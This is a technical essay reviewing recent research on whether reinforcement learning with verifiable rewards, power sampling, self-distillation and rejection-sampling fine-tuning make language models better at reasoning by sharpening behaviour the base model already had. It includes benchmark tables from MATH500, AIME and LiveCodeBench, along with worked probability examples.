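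Their most surprising result is that mild sharpening can increase coverage. For the Instruct model on MATH500, pass@k fell as α increased, as one would expect from a narrower distribution, but the mildest sharpening, α = 1.5, raised pass@k at large k. This is possible because pass@k depends only on the total probability of correct responses to each problem. Suppose one correct response has probability 0.01, and 990 different wrong responses have probability 0.001 each. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the correct response's probability to 0.09, and pass@10 from 10% to 62%. Likelihood sharpening can therefore make a rare correct response easier to sample when each wrong response is even rarer. The evidence comes from one model on one benchmark, but it means that a rise in pass@k after training doesn't rule out sharpening.

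### When likelier responses outvote better ones

Sharpening can also raise the total probability of correct responses and still make a majority vote worse. Suppose three different responses reach the correct answer with probability 0.12 each, one response reaches a wrong answer with probability 0.22, and 42 other responses, with probability 0.01 each, all give different wrong answers. The correct answer leads by 0.36 to 0.22. Squaring each response's probability and rescaling raises the correct answer to 0.45 but the wrong one to 0.51, so the wrong answer wins the majority vote.

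Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found this pattern in practice in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. They drew eight ordinary responses per problem from each of three models, then compared a plain vote with one that weights each response by π_base³, which adjusts base samples to estimate the power distribution at α = 4. The weighted method did worse in seven of nine pairings of model and benchmark, including all six decided by a vote on the final answer. The other three used code, where a similarity measure picks the most typical program. In the worst case, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% for a single response.

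A response whose log-probability is only 2 higher than another's gets about 400 times the weight, so a single response often decides the vote. The experiment is therefore close to a test of picking the likeliest of eight responses. Yang and colleagues did not draw fresh samples from a power sampler. When they replaced raw likelihood with each response's rank among the eight and capped the advantage of the top ranks, the large losses disappeared. Likelihood seems to contain some information about correctness, but relying on it too heavily discards the agreement between different solutions, which is often better evidence.

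### A harder benchmark

MATH500 leaves a strong base model little room to improve. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, repeated the comparison on harder problems, mainly with Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it with GRPO on competition mathematics, without imitation training first, and removed training problems that duplicated those in the 2022 and 2023 AIME sets. They ran power sampling with Karan and Du's settings, except for a limit of 8,192 tokens per response.

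| Benchmark | Model | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

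On MATH500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain, far less than the 86% in Karan and Du's experiments. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, because ordinary sampling here already used a temperature of 0.6 and cut off the least likely tokens. But for the Qwen models, Karan and Du's method still closed 61% to 70% of the gap between low-temperature sampling and RL. The rest of the difference probably comes from the models and more effective RL training.

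On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain over ordinary sampling and didn't meaningfully beat greedy decoding. An inaccurate sampler may be part of the reason, since ten rewrites per block are even less likely to be enough for longer responses. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. A more accurate sampler wouldn't necessarily help, though, because repetitive text is highly predictable and a search for likely text tends to find it.

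Response length is another reason to doubt that likelihood explains the gain. The RL model's responses on AIME averaged 6,504 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model. The bias toward short responses would tend to have the opposite effect.

### Borrowing a few of the trained model's words

Zhang and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models to find where the RL gain comes from. At every step, both models compute their most likely next token from the same text. If the two tokens match, the program samples the next token from the base model, and if they differ, it uses the RL model's token. The base model then continues from the text with that token added.

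The two models' top tokens differed at about 4% of positions. Using the RL model's token at those positions raised the other model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH500, the same substitution recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for the three models.

In a response of about 6,200 tokens, 4% is roughly 250 tokens, so the hybrid borrows a small share of the text, but that share still involves many separate decisions. All of the hybrid's responses to the AIME problems began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested how much that word alone could raise accuracy. The table shows accuracy on the 120 problems, with 16 responses to each.

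| Method | pass@1 | Share of RL gain | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 0% | 30.0 |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% | 35.0 |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token wherever the models differ | 14.7 | 51% | 36.7 |
| Hybrid | 18.4 | 90.5% | 43.3 |
| RL model | 19.3 | 100% | 40.0 |

The base model writes everything after the forced opening without help, so this part of the gain is almost pure elicitation. The base model could already solve these problems more often than it did, and it needed only one forced word to do so. The 35% figure is rough, because forcing "Alright, I", which is also how the RL model usually begins, recovered only about 17%. The base model's accuracy also varied by about 2 points between runs.

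The third row of the table is a control to test whether the hybrid does better only because it stops sampling at random when the models disagree. Using the base model's top token at those positions added 1.5 points to the forced opening's score, while using the RL model's top token added 5.2. Most of the later gain therefore depends on which token the RL model ranks highest.

Those choices were hard to imitate with simple rules. When Zhang and colleagues forced "Wait" into the base model's text at positions chosen by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5%, even though the RL model writes the word about 5.7 times per response and the base model only 0.3 times. Opening and pause words made up only about 3% of the replacements in a sample of successful hybrid responses, while three quarters were ordinary changes of wording. Some of these changes may matter a good deal and others not at all, and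 the experiment can't separate them.

### Accuracy without the loss of coverage

In a separate run with at least 256 responses per problem, the RL model's lead over its base disappeared at large k, as in many earlier comparisons, but the hybrid kept its lead.

| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
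| RL model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

At 256 attempts, the hybrid leads the RL model by 6.1 points, with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 11.0. Its lead over the base model is about as large, but its 95% interval just includes zero. The hybrid also runs both models at every step, so each attempt takes more compute.

The hybrid's advantage came from combining the reliable RL model and the more varied base model within each response. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a mixture that drew each response entirely from one model, 92% from the RL model and 8% from the base model. This mixture matched the hybrid's pass@1 but reached only 61.5% at 256 attempts. The RL model's better decisions therefore don't seem to require its loss of variety.

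None of this shows that RL gave the model solutions that the base model couldn't produce. The hybrid solved 19 problems that the base model missed in 16 attempts, but the base model's coverage doubled between 16 and 256 attempts, so it might have solved some of those 19 with more attempts.

### Why a few changed words can still be reweighting

Changing 4% of the tokens may sound unlike reweighting whole responses, but reward reweighting can work in just this way. Consider the base model restricted to correct responses, which is the limit of pure reward reweighting. After a text s, its probability for the next token v is

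π\*(v | s) = π_base(v | s) × P(correct | s, v) / P(correct | s)

where P(correct | …) is the chance that the base model, continuing from that point, reaches a correct answer. At most positions the next token hardly affects that chance, so the ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays the same. Where the choice does matter, the order of preference can flip. Suppose the base model continues with "So" with probability 0.6, "Wait" with probability 0.3, and something else with probability 0.1. If its chance of success is 20% after "Wait" and 5% otherwise, reweighting raises "Wait" to 0.63 and lowers "So" to 0.32.

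The power distribution's factor ζ also depends on the rest of the response, but it measures how predictable the rest is, while this ratio measures how likely it is to be right. On easy problems, more predictable continuations are often also more likely to be right. On AIME, where the base model is wrong 90% of the time, predictability is a poor guide to correctness. Even if RLVR only reweights, this would explain why power sampling does well on MATH500 and poorly on AIME.

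Likelihood sharpening, as implemented so far, therefore doesn't account for the AIME gain. Reward reweighting might, but the fit isn't exact. Pure reweighting would leave unimportant wording alone, and many of the RL model's changes look like paraphrases. Pure reweighting also can't explain the RL model's weak results at large k. The hybrid, with higher accuracy and no measured loss of coverage, looks more like pure reweighting than the RL model does.

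A direct test would have the base model finish the response many times from each of the two tokens at the positions where the models disagree, to estimate the formula's two success rates. If RLVR only reweights, the base model should succeed more often after the RL model's token. If that token helps only when the RL model also writes the rest, training has changed more than the choice between existing paths.

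### Training that moves in a straight line

How models change during training is another kind of evidence. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026, first posted in January) fitted a straight line to each weight's value over the training steps. In their main run, the line explained more than 70% of the variation for over 70% of the weights. For ordinary training on example responses, the typical figure was about 40%. The log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of the base model's responses also changed almost linearly, with those of "wait" and "but", for instance, rising steadily. The pattern held across 13 settings, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

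Wang and colleagues attribute this to noisy rewards. A pass-or-fail reward on a long response gives every token the same credit, so most of the signal for any single token is noise. Over many steps the noise cancels out, leaving a steady push toward patterns common to successful responses. They prove that, as long as the weights stay close to their starting values, the GRPO update points roughly along one fixed direction, which is the average change that would make the base model's successes more likely. In a supporting experiment, adding random noise to ordinary training on examples raised the median R² from 0.43 to as much as 0.58.

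The line can also be used for prediction. Extending the trend in token scores from two earlier checkpoints gave 44.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 41.9% for real training. In another experiment, alternating 20 steps of training with 100 steps of extrapolation reached 38% after 180 steps of actual training, while ordinary training needed 1,100. Extrapolating too far lowered accuracy.

If later training can be predicted from earlier training, it mostly strengthens changes that began early, which fits the sharpening view. But an R² of 0.7 is a lenient standard. A straight line fitted to a clearly curved quantity, one that grows with the square of time, has an R² of 0.94. The token measurements also use responses that the base model wrote, so they can't detect new kinds of response. And a straight line doesn't rule out large changes, since a steady rise in log-odds can eventually make a very rare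 answer the usual one.

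## Training on unfiltered output: self-distillation

Power sampling and RLVR both favour some outputs over others. Self-distillation in its plainest form doesn't. In the four-answer example, it left the probabilities unchanged on average, and the same holds for a network's weights. Training on a token v moves the weights in the direction ∇ log p(v), the slope of that token's log-probability with respect to each weight. If the model itself draws the tokens, the average movement is

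Σ p(v) ∇ log p(v) = Σ ∇p(v) = ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. Yet self-distilled models often do improve. Two things can break the balance: a penalty that training places on complicated solutions, and the settings of the sampling program.

### Repeated fitting in kernel regression

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) studied self-distillation in kernel regression, a classical way of fitting a curve to noisy points, in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*. Kernel regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty, which is a constant c times a measure of the curve's complexity, such as how sharply it bends. Self-distillation then replaces the original data with the curve's values at the same points and fits a new curve to them.

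The data can be split into independent components, each one a pattern across the points. Each pattern has an eigenvalue d, which is large for patterns that the penalty tolerates (usually smooth ones) and small for those it discourages. Every fit multiplies component k by

d_k / (c + d_k)

With c = 1 and eigenvalues of 9 and 1, each round multiplies the strong component by 0.9 and the weak one by 0.5. After five rounds, 0.59 of the strong component and 0.03 of the weak one remain. Both have shrunk, but the ratio of strong to weak has grown from 1 to about 19.

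This can help at first because noise affects every component, while the real pattern is often mostly in the strong ones. Suppose the true values are 1 for the strong component and 0 for the weak one, but noise raises the weak one to 0.5 in the data. The first round below trains on the data, and the later ones train on the model's own predictions.

| Round | Strong component (truth: 1) | Weak component (truth: 0) | Total squared error |
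|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.052 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.168 |

One round of self-distillation reduces the error because it removes more noise than signal. By the third round, little noise is left, so further rounds mostly remove signal, and the model underfits.

The example keeps c fixed. Mobahi and colleagues instead fix how much error each fit may have, which makes c grow as the values shrink. Later rounds then shrink the components faster, until the curve is zero everywhere. In their own example, with 11 noisy points from a sine wave, the fit improved, then became too flat, and collapsed after four rounds. Over more than ten rounds with image classifiers, accuracy on the original training labels kept falling, while accuracy on new images rose and then fell. Stopping an ordinary training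 run at the same training error didn't give the same test performance, so self-distillation isn't equivalent to stopping training early.

Every multiplier is between zero and one, so no round can introduce a pattern that the original fit lacked, and the model improves only by discarding patterns. This is a useful analogy for language models, but it doesn't prove that they behave the same way. The theorem covers squared error, and it applies to neural networks only to the extent that they behave like kernel regression, as very wide ones can. Language models also usually train on sampled text, whereas the regression trains on its exact predictions.

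### One unchecked program per problem

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) at Apple had language models write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. They discarded empty answers and one-line stubs, but did not run the programs or compare them with known solutions. They then fine-tuned each model on its own answers in the ordinary way. The problems came from outside, but every answer came from the model, so this is a closed loop.

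The sampling settings kept the loop from leaving the model unchanged, because they made the training text differ systematically from what the model would have written at its normal settings. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the team sampled at a temperature of 1.6, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. At each position, the program kept only the 20 most likely tokens (a *top-k* of 20), then narrowed these to the smallest group of leading tokens that held at least 80% of their combined probability (a *top-p* of 0.8).

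The table shows percentages of problems solved on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent programming problems.

| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@5 before | pass@5 after | Hard pass@5 before | Hard pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 | 31.1 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 | 16.5 | 34.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
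| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 | 59.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 | 45.8 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

All six models improved, though most of the large gains came from the two Qwen Instruct models. On an older and larger set of problems, GPT-OSS-20B's pass@5 fell by 1.3 points.

Changing the base model's temperature did not produce the same effect. Across the temperatures Zhang and colleagues tried, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The trained model beat the best of these settings by 11.8 points overall, and by 19.4 points on pass@5 for hard problems. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the lead in pass@1 was only 1.1 points. The comparison covered ordinary token-by-token decoding, not power sampling.

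### Locks and forks

To explain the gains, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of position in a program. At a *lock*, only one or a few tokens are right. After "if n ==", for example, the program usually needs one particular value. The model gives that value most of the probability but spreads a little over many wrong tokens. At a *fork*, several tokens could each begin a good solution, such as a loop, a recursive function or a new data structure.

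A low temperature makes the model less likely to make errors at locks but reduces variety at forks. A high temperature does the opposite. Since the sampling program uses one temperature for the whole response, any setting is a compromise.

Training with truncation can affect locks and forks differently. Suppose that at a lock, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.95, and 100 stray tokens share the other 0.05 equally. At a fork, three good options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.15, and 100 stray tokens again share the remaining 0.05. The sampling settings for Qwen3-30B-Instruct would turn these probabilities into the following training targets.

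| Position | Token | Base model | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Right token | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| | All stray tokens | 0.05 | 0 |
| Fork | Option A | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| | Option B | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| | Option C | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| | All stray tokens | 0.05 | 0 |

The stray tokens disappear at both positions. At the fork, the three good options also become closer to equally likely, so option C appears more often.

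The training loss at each position has a part for each change. Zhang and colleagues show that it equals

−log K + (1 − T) · H + T · D_KL(q ‖ p_T) + constant

where T is the sampling temperature and K is the total probability that the model in training gives to the kept tokens. The first term falls as K rises, so it pushes probability out of the tail. The paper calls this *support compression*. H is the Rényi entropy, a relative of ordinary entropy, of the model's probabilities over the kept tokens. When T is above 1, its coefficient is negative, so training lowers the loss by making those probabilities more even. This is *reshaping within the support*. The last variable term compares the target q with p_T, the trained model's probabilities over the kept tokens at temperature T, and keeps them close to the base model's preferences. At a lock, where perhaps one token survives truncation, only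 support compression has much to do.

A toy model in the paper shows how the two effects combine. To succeed, a program must make an initial choice, pass one fork, and then pass three locks, and any wrong token ends the attempt. Before training, the best single temperature was 0.64, which gave an 8.3% chance of success. After training on its own truncated samples, the best temperature was 2.09 and the chance rose to 13.8%. Training had made wrong tokens at the locks unlikely enough to allow a much higher temperature, which helped at the fork. Qwen3-30B-Instruct changed similarly. After training, it had less probability in the tail, but more of its leading tokens remained available when the temperature went up.

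### How trimming a tail can widen reach

Removing unlikely tokens can increase what a model is able to do, because most of those tokens ruin the answer and a long program gives them many chances to appear. If a solution has 100 lock positions and the model gets each one right with probability 0.99, it gets all 100 right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. At 0.999 each, the probability is 0.90.

The arithmetic is the same as for the earlier 50-step solutions, and the effect grows with length. With 1,000 locks, the chance of getting them all right rises from about 1 in 23,000 to 37%. Here, however, the model improves without any external check on its output.

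The gain depends on the discarded tokens being mistakes. If a good solution begins with a token that truncation removes, training makes that solution harder to find. Suppose the token has a probability of 0.001 and the rest of the solution is easy. The base model has a 95% chance of sampling the token at least once in 3,000 attempts, while the trained model might almost never sample it. Truncation can therefore make solutions easier to find on most problems while making a few unusual solutions almost impossible to find.

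### Is this sharpening?

The Apple result isn't likelihood sharpening in the usual sense, which would make the model increasingly favour its most likely response. Sampling at a temperature of 1.6 instead makes the probabilities of the leading options at a fork more even. The result isn't reward reweighting either, because the loop contains no information about which programs work.

Zhang and colleagues tested how little correctness matters by sampling Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a temperature of 2.0 without truncation. About 62% of the answers contained no extractable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. Training on this text still raised pass@1 to 48.1% and pass@5 to 64.0%. Those figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of 100 combinations of checkpoint and temperature, chosen using the test problems themselves. But 62 of the 100 combinations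 beat the base model's pass@1, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

Whether the result is sharpening in the broader sense depends on how often the base model could already solve the newly solved problems. The team drew ten answers per problem and reported only pass@1 and pass@5. These are far too few attempts to tell, because base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with models trained by RLVR.

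The larger gains at pass@5, which the paper takes as a sign that the model kept its variety, are weaker evidence than they look. Pass@5 can rise more than pass@1 even if the correct answers are all alike. For example, if a problem's success rate rises from 10% to 20%, pass@1 rises by 10 points and pass@5 by 26. The results do rule out a severe collapse in which the model repeats one answer per problem, because pass@5 would then be close to pass@1.

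A different way of decoding might also recover the gain. If the model learned its training targets perfectly, its next-token probabilities would be the base model's after the training-time temperature and truncation. A decoder could compute these probabilities from the base model without any training, then apply the evaluation settings in a second pass. Zhang and colleagues show that no single-pass decoder can treat locks and forks as differently as the trained model does, but their argument doesn't cover a decoder with two passes. If such a decoder matched the trained model, the loop would only have stored a better sampling rule in the weights. If it fell short, the rest of the gain would have to come from generalisation, where training at one position changes the model's behaviour at others.

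The gibberish experiment allows a simple version of this test. Without truncation in training, a perfectly fitted model sampled at temperature 0.9 would behave like the base model at temperature 1.8 (2.0 × 0.9). Running the base model at 1.8, with the same truncation at evaluation, would show how much of the improvement required training.

The method did harm mainly outside competitive programming. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about 2 points of their earlier scores on tests of mathematics, other coding and general knowledge. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME problems, and from 47.5% to 31.7% on writing shell scripts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the same AIME problems, often because it wrote a block of code instead of giving a number, a habit strengthened by training on its own programs.

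### When unfiltered training hurts

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, had less success with unfiltered output. They gave Qwen3-4B mathematics, science and programming questions without answers, and trained it on its own solutions. One version of the training set included every properly finished solution. The other versions included only solutions that the model had also judged and accepted.

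The model judged each solution in three steps. It predicted the question from the solution alone and compared its prediction with the real question, then checked for factual and logical errors, and finally judged whether the solution was complete and correct. In the strictest version, the model wrote eight solutions per question and repeated each check five times, and a solution had to pass every time. The table shows pass@1 on the test benchmarks, two for each subject.

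| Subject | Benchmark | Before training | Trained on unfiltered solutions | Trained after the strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | LiveCodeBench v5 | 45.1 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| | LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2026 | 59.3 | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| | HMMT 2025 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 50.8 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| | Humanity's Last Exam | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 |

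Unfiltered training lowered scores only in programming, the one subject Apple's models had trained on. It raised scores in mathematics and science, though by less than filtered training did.

The losses in programming are also small compared with the differences between similar filters. On LiveCodeBench v6, the loosest filter raised the score by 1.9 points when the model wrote one solution per question but lowered it by 2.3 when it wrote four. The results are good evidence that raw self-training doesn't reliably help with code, but weaker evidence that it reliably hurts.

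Several differences could explain why Apple's models improved and this one didn't. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with a top-p of 0.95. In the fork example, those settings would raise option A from 0.50 to 0.57 and lower option C from 0.15 to 0.13, whereas Apple's settings for Qwen3-30B-Instruct raised C to 0.21. Lee and Liang's training text was therefore more predictable, and less varied at forks, than the model's normal output. But temperature can't be the whole explanation, because Apple also used 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with tighter truncation, and that model improved.

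Lee and Liang also trained more intensively than Apple, with a peak learning rate four times as high and 4,000 steps on batches of 64 examples. Apple trained its Thinking models, which write out long reasoning like this version of Qwen3-4B, for only 300 steps on batches of 32. In the regression example, too much self-distillation turned a gain into a loss, and something similar may have happened here. The two teams also used different versions of Qwen3-4B and different problem sets. Running both recipes on one model would show which of these differences matters.

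Filtering worked best when it was strict and applied to many solutions. On the two mathematics benchmarks, the three-part check gave an average gain of 8.4 points, compared with 4.9 for a single question about whether the solution was correct. Adding more training data by keeping every accepted solution, instead of one per problem, also reduced the gain to 4.9 points.

Lee and Liang also applied the same filter without any training. For each test problem, the model wrote up to eight solutions, judged them, and returned one that passed, using up to 168 model calls. This raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2026 to 68.0%, compared with 69.3% for a single answer from the trained model. For Qwen3-8B, filtering alone scored higher than training on the same benchmark, at 67.7% against 64.7%. The base models could already reach most of this accuracy by judging their own work, and the loop mainly reduced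 the number of calls needed, which is close to what the sharpening view predicts.

### Giving the teacher extra context

In other recent methods, the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen something extra. The best-developed example is SDPO, which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, tested on science questions, tool use and programming. The model first attempts a problem. A second copy, the teacher, then receives the same problem along with the error message from the failed attempt, or a successful attempt from the same batch. The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the original attempt token by token and computes how likely each possible next token is, given what it now knows. Training moves the model toward those probabilities. At each position, a token v gets the advantage

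log [π(v | problem, feedback, text so far) / π(v | problem, text so far)]

which is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. In one example, a program that should have left out the number n included it. Once the teacher had the feedback "Don't include n", its probabilities differed from the model's mainly at the few tokens that set the end of the range. GRPO would have given every token in the program the same negative advantage.

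On LiveCodeBench v6, Qwen3-8B rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO's advantage depended on how well the model could use feedback. SDPO did little better than GRPO on the smallest Qwen3 models and worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

This form of self-distillation isn't a closed loop, because the error messages come from running the code. Even when the extra context is one of the model's own solutions, that solution has passed a test. In shorter training runs by Hübotter and colleagues, the model reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with its own successful solutions alone, and 48.3% with both.

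An error message can also help when every attempt has failed, a case in which ordinary RLVR learns nothing. On very hard programming problems, where the base model had less than a 3% chance of success in 64 attempts, SDPO trained on one problem at a time and needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of finding a solution. Because the feedback contains more information than a right-or-wrong verdict, the loop can move toward a rare solution before it has found one. This avoids the search problem on which the sharpening view of RLVR depends.

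The extra context can also be a written critique. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a model that revises its answer after reading one, then learns to give the better answer without the critique. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that for a broad family of these training objectives, including the one behind SDPO, even an idealised update doesn't always increase the average reward, despite the teacher's extra context.

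## Training on correct samples only: rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is plain self-distillation with a check that removes wrong answers before training. It is the simplest loop that gives the model outside information about correctness.

### The algorithm

The loop starts from a set of problems with known answers, or problems whose solutions a program can test.

1. The current model writes k solutions to each problem.
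2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key, or runs the tests, and discards the failures.
3. Training raises the probability of the remaining solutions, token by token, as if a person had written them.
4. The new model writes fresh solutions, and the cycle repeats.

STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, ran this cycle on written reasoning and gave the model hints on problems it failed. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues described the version without hints, which they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). ReST, from the same year, scored answers on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong. ReST-EM, from late 2023, returned to a right-or-wrong check and retrained the original model in every round to limit overfitting.

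In plain self-distillation, the average push on the weights was zero. With the filter, the sum covers only correct answers, so it no longer cancels:

Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇ P(correct | x)

On average, one small training step on fresh correct samples moves the weights in the direction that raises the pass rate, which is also the goal of RLVR. The methods differ in practice because rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually takes many steps on one fixed batch and does not directly use incorrect samples.

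### What exact filtering preserves

If training reproduced the distribution of kept solutions exactly, the model would produce only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as before. This is the reward reweighting from the four-answer example. A second exact round would change nothing on these problems, because every new sample would already pass.

So if a real loop loses variety among the correct solutions to a problem, the filter alone can't be the cause. The narrowing has three likely sources.

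One is the balance between problems. Filtering gives each problem a weight equal to its pass rate. With 100 samples per problem, the training set might look like this:

| Problem | Pass rate | Expected correct solutions | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 90 | 64% |
| Medium | 0.50 | 50 | 35% |
| Hard | 0.01 | 1 | 0.7% |

The three problems were equally common before filtering, but afterward the hard one has almost disappeared, and 37% of the time it contributes nothing. Keeping at most one solution per problem would even out the counts, but it couldn't add a solution the model never wrote. RLVR avoids part of this imbalance because groups in which every attempt succeeds provide no training signal.

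Finite sampling can also miss rare methods. The hard problem's single example can show only one method, however many the model could have used.

The third source is repeated training on near-duplicates. Many of the 90 solutions to the easy problem will be the same argument in slightly different words. An exact fit would give these texts probability in proportion to their frequency, but a real network is trained on the batch several times and can give them more. It can then start using the same argument on problems where another method would work better.

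### Showing the model the answer

With plain filtering, a model learns nothing from a problem it fails every time. For such problems, STaR gives the model the correct answer and prompts it to generate reasoning that leads to that answer. STaR then removes the answer from the prompt and trains the model on the reasoning as if the model had worked unaided.

In theory, the hint replaces a long search. If the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, seeing the answer would limit it to reasoning that ends there:

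π(reasoning | problem, answer) = π(reasoning, answer | problem) / π(answer | problem)

Filtering on the final answer produces this same distribution, but at a pass rate of 0.01 it needs about a hundred samples where sampling with the hint would need one. The hint also provides more information, because a whole number from 0 to 999 can contain almost ten bits, while a verdict on one attempt contains at most one.

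Real models aren't this consistent. A model that has seen the answer can write plausible steps that don't support it, and the filter won't remove them because it checks only the answer, which was in the prompt.

### Tail narrowing

In *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, Ding, Xi and colleagues (November 2024) linked the imbalance between problems to stalling in these loops. On GSM8K, most of the improvement came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two samples per question, three of the four models ended up worse than after ordinary training on human solutions.

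They found that the models' own solutions came disproportionately from easier questions and were shorter and more predictable than the human ones. They call this loss of hard and unusual examples *tail narrowing*, and argue that it gets worse with each round. They compared model-written solutions with human ones, so the results are better evidence that the training data is skewed than that the skew grows. Model-written text would probably be more predictable than human text even without a loop.

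To test remedies, Ding and colleagues added extra sampling on questions the model got right less than half the time. Some versions only allowed more attempts, while others gave the model help. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B after four rounds. The training questions came from the "familiar" datasets, not the "new" ones.

| Extra sampling on hard questions | Total samples (millions) | Training questions solved | Accuracy, familiar datasets | Accuracy, new datasets |
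|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 68.6% | 36.9% | 39.1% |
| Up to 64 unaided attempts | 0.85 | 86.4% | 38.2% | 38.3% |
| Up to 128 unaided attempts | 1.26 | 88.7% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| With the final answer | 0.31 | 98.5% | 38.7% | 40.2% |
| With a full human solution | 0.29 | 99.8% | 39.1% | 41.1% |
| With a stronger model's feedback | 0.31 | 97.3% | 39.3% | 41.1% |
| With the first steps of a human solution | 0.32 | 90.2% | 41.6% | 41.3% |

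The rows with unaided attempts are the clearest test of balance, because the only outside information is the verdict on each attempt. Allowing up to 64 attempts raised accuracy on the familiar datasets by 1.3 to 3.0 points across the four models, but results on the new datasets were mixed. Raising the limit to 128 brought no consistent further gain. Imbalance therefore seems to explain only part of the stall.

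Guided sampling did better with far fewer samples. It also added human reasoning or a stronger model's comments, so the extra accuracy may come from that content as well as from better balance.

The results also support the worry about hints. When the prompt included the final answer, the model reached the right answer on 98.5% of the training questions, but it ended up less accurate than the version given only the first steps, which did so on 90.2%. When the model was given a full human solution, it tended to skip steps, which Ding and colleagues call hint short-cutting. Giving only the first steps makes success more likely while still requiring the model to work out the rest.

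### Higher accuracy, less variety

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) looked at what else changes as accuracy rises. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions, drawing 50 samples per problem in each round. They compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and a version that alternated between the two. DPO trains on pairs of solutions and raises the probability of the correct one relative to the wrong one.

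All three methods raised pass@1, though the gains levelled off after four or five rounds. With plain filtering, Llama-2-7B went from 41.6% to 53.9% on GSM8K. But as pass@1 rose, the models' solutions became less varied, and their performance fell on problems unlike those in the training set. The paper calls this *self-improvement reversal*.

Some loss of variety may be harmless, since a model that stops making many different mistakes also becomes less varied. The decline on unfamiliar problems is more serious. Exact reweighting of correct answers wouldn't cause it, which suggests interference between problems or overfitting. Overfitting is plausible because every round reused the same questions and continued training the previous round's model.

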